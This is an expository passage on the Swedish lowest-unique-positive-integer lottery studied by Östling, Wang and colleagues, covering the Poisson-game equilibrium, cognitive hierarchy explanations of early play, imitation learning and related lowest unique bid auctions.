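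In 2007 a Swedish gambling company ran a daily lottery in which each player picked a whole number from 1 to 99,999. The winner was the player with the lowest number that nobody else had picked. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (Östling, Wang and colleagues, 2011) analysed 49 consecutive days of play, with tens of thousands of entries a day. Few other tests of game theory have involved so many people.

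Players can't know how many others will enter, so Östling and colleagues used a Poisson game, in which the number of players is random and follows a Poisson distribution. Roger Myerson developed this type of game in the late 1990s. It makes the calculation much easier. If n people play on average and each picks number k with probability pₖ, the number of people who pick k also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean fₖ = npₖ, and is independent of how many pick the other numbers. A player also learns nothing about how many others there are from the fact that she is playing.

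The chance that nobody else picks k is exp(−fₖ), and the chance that exactly one person picks a lower number j is fⱼ exp(−fⱼ). Someone who picks k therefore wins with probability

exp(−fₖ) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − fⱼ exp(−fⱼ)),

where the product runs over all numbers below k. In equilibrium this must be the same for every number in use. Setting it equal for k and k + 1 gives

exp(fₖ₊₁) = exp(fₖ) − fₖ.

Each number is therefore slightly less popular than the one before. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (2023) restates the general result that this equilibrium is unique and gives every number some chance of being picked.

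With an average of 50,000 players, the formula predicts about 10.8 entries on number 1, 10.6 on number 1,000, 9.1 on number 4,000 and 6.8 on number 5,000. Predicted entries then fall sharply, to almost none above 5,200. A player who picks 1 wins only if nobody else does, which has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Every other number in use gives the same chance of winning.

Players could hardly have calculated this equilibrium. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, an earlier version of the study, that people initially picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers. Over the following weeks, the distribution of choices moved surprisingly close to equilibrium. A scaled-down laboratory version showed similar patterns, so a peculiarity of the Swedish lottery is less likely to explain the results.

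The Poisson assumption is only an approximation. With a mean of 50,000, it implies that the daily number of entries typically differs from the mean by about 220, but the real number varied far more. The laboratory version also matters because it let the researchers control how the number of players varied.

### Why the early choices were wrong, and how they improved

The cognitive hierarchy described earlier can explain both kinds of early error. Level-0 players pick at random from all 99,999 numbers, so most of their choices are far too high. If all 50,000 players did this, each number would get half an entry on average, and there would be about a 61% chance that nobody picked number 1. Level-1 players expect such opponents, so they pick very low numbers. Wang and Östling found that a cognitive hierarchy with payoff-dependent errors accounts for the main differences between the data and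 the equilibrium.

A hierarchy of fixed beliefs doesn't explain why play improved. Later work on the same lottery studies imitation, which requires players to know only each day's winning number. A number's chance of winning is how many entries it has times each entry's chance of winning. Copying winners therefore favours numbers in proportion to both their popularity and their payoff, as the replicator equation does. Numbers that are too crowded seldom win, so they lose players to less crowded ones.

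Literal copying would fail, since thousands of people would pick yesterday's winner and none of them could win. Imitators have to spread out over similar numbers, such as those slightly above or below it. The modeller must decide how far they spread, which makes the data somewhat easier to fit. Imitation is also compatible with the cognitive hierarchy, which can describe the first days while imitation describes the later movement.

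In a lowest unique bid auction, people pay to place bids, and the lowest bid that nobody else has made wins the item at that price. *Equilibrium strategy and population-size effects in lowest unique bid auctions* (2011) compares a Poisson-game equilibrium with data from a bidding website. The equilibrium fits very well when there are few bidders, but in large auctions the distribution of bids has a different shape. The paper suggests that large populations may be unable to adapt to this game. But the Swedish lottery shows that a large population can come close to equilibrium in a similar game, at least when the rules stay the same and the winning number is published every day.
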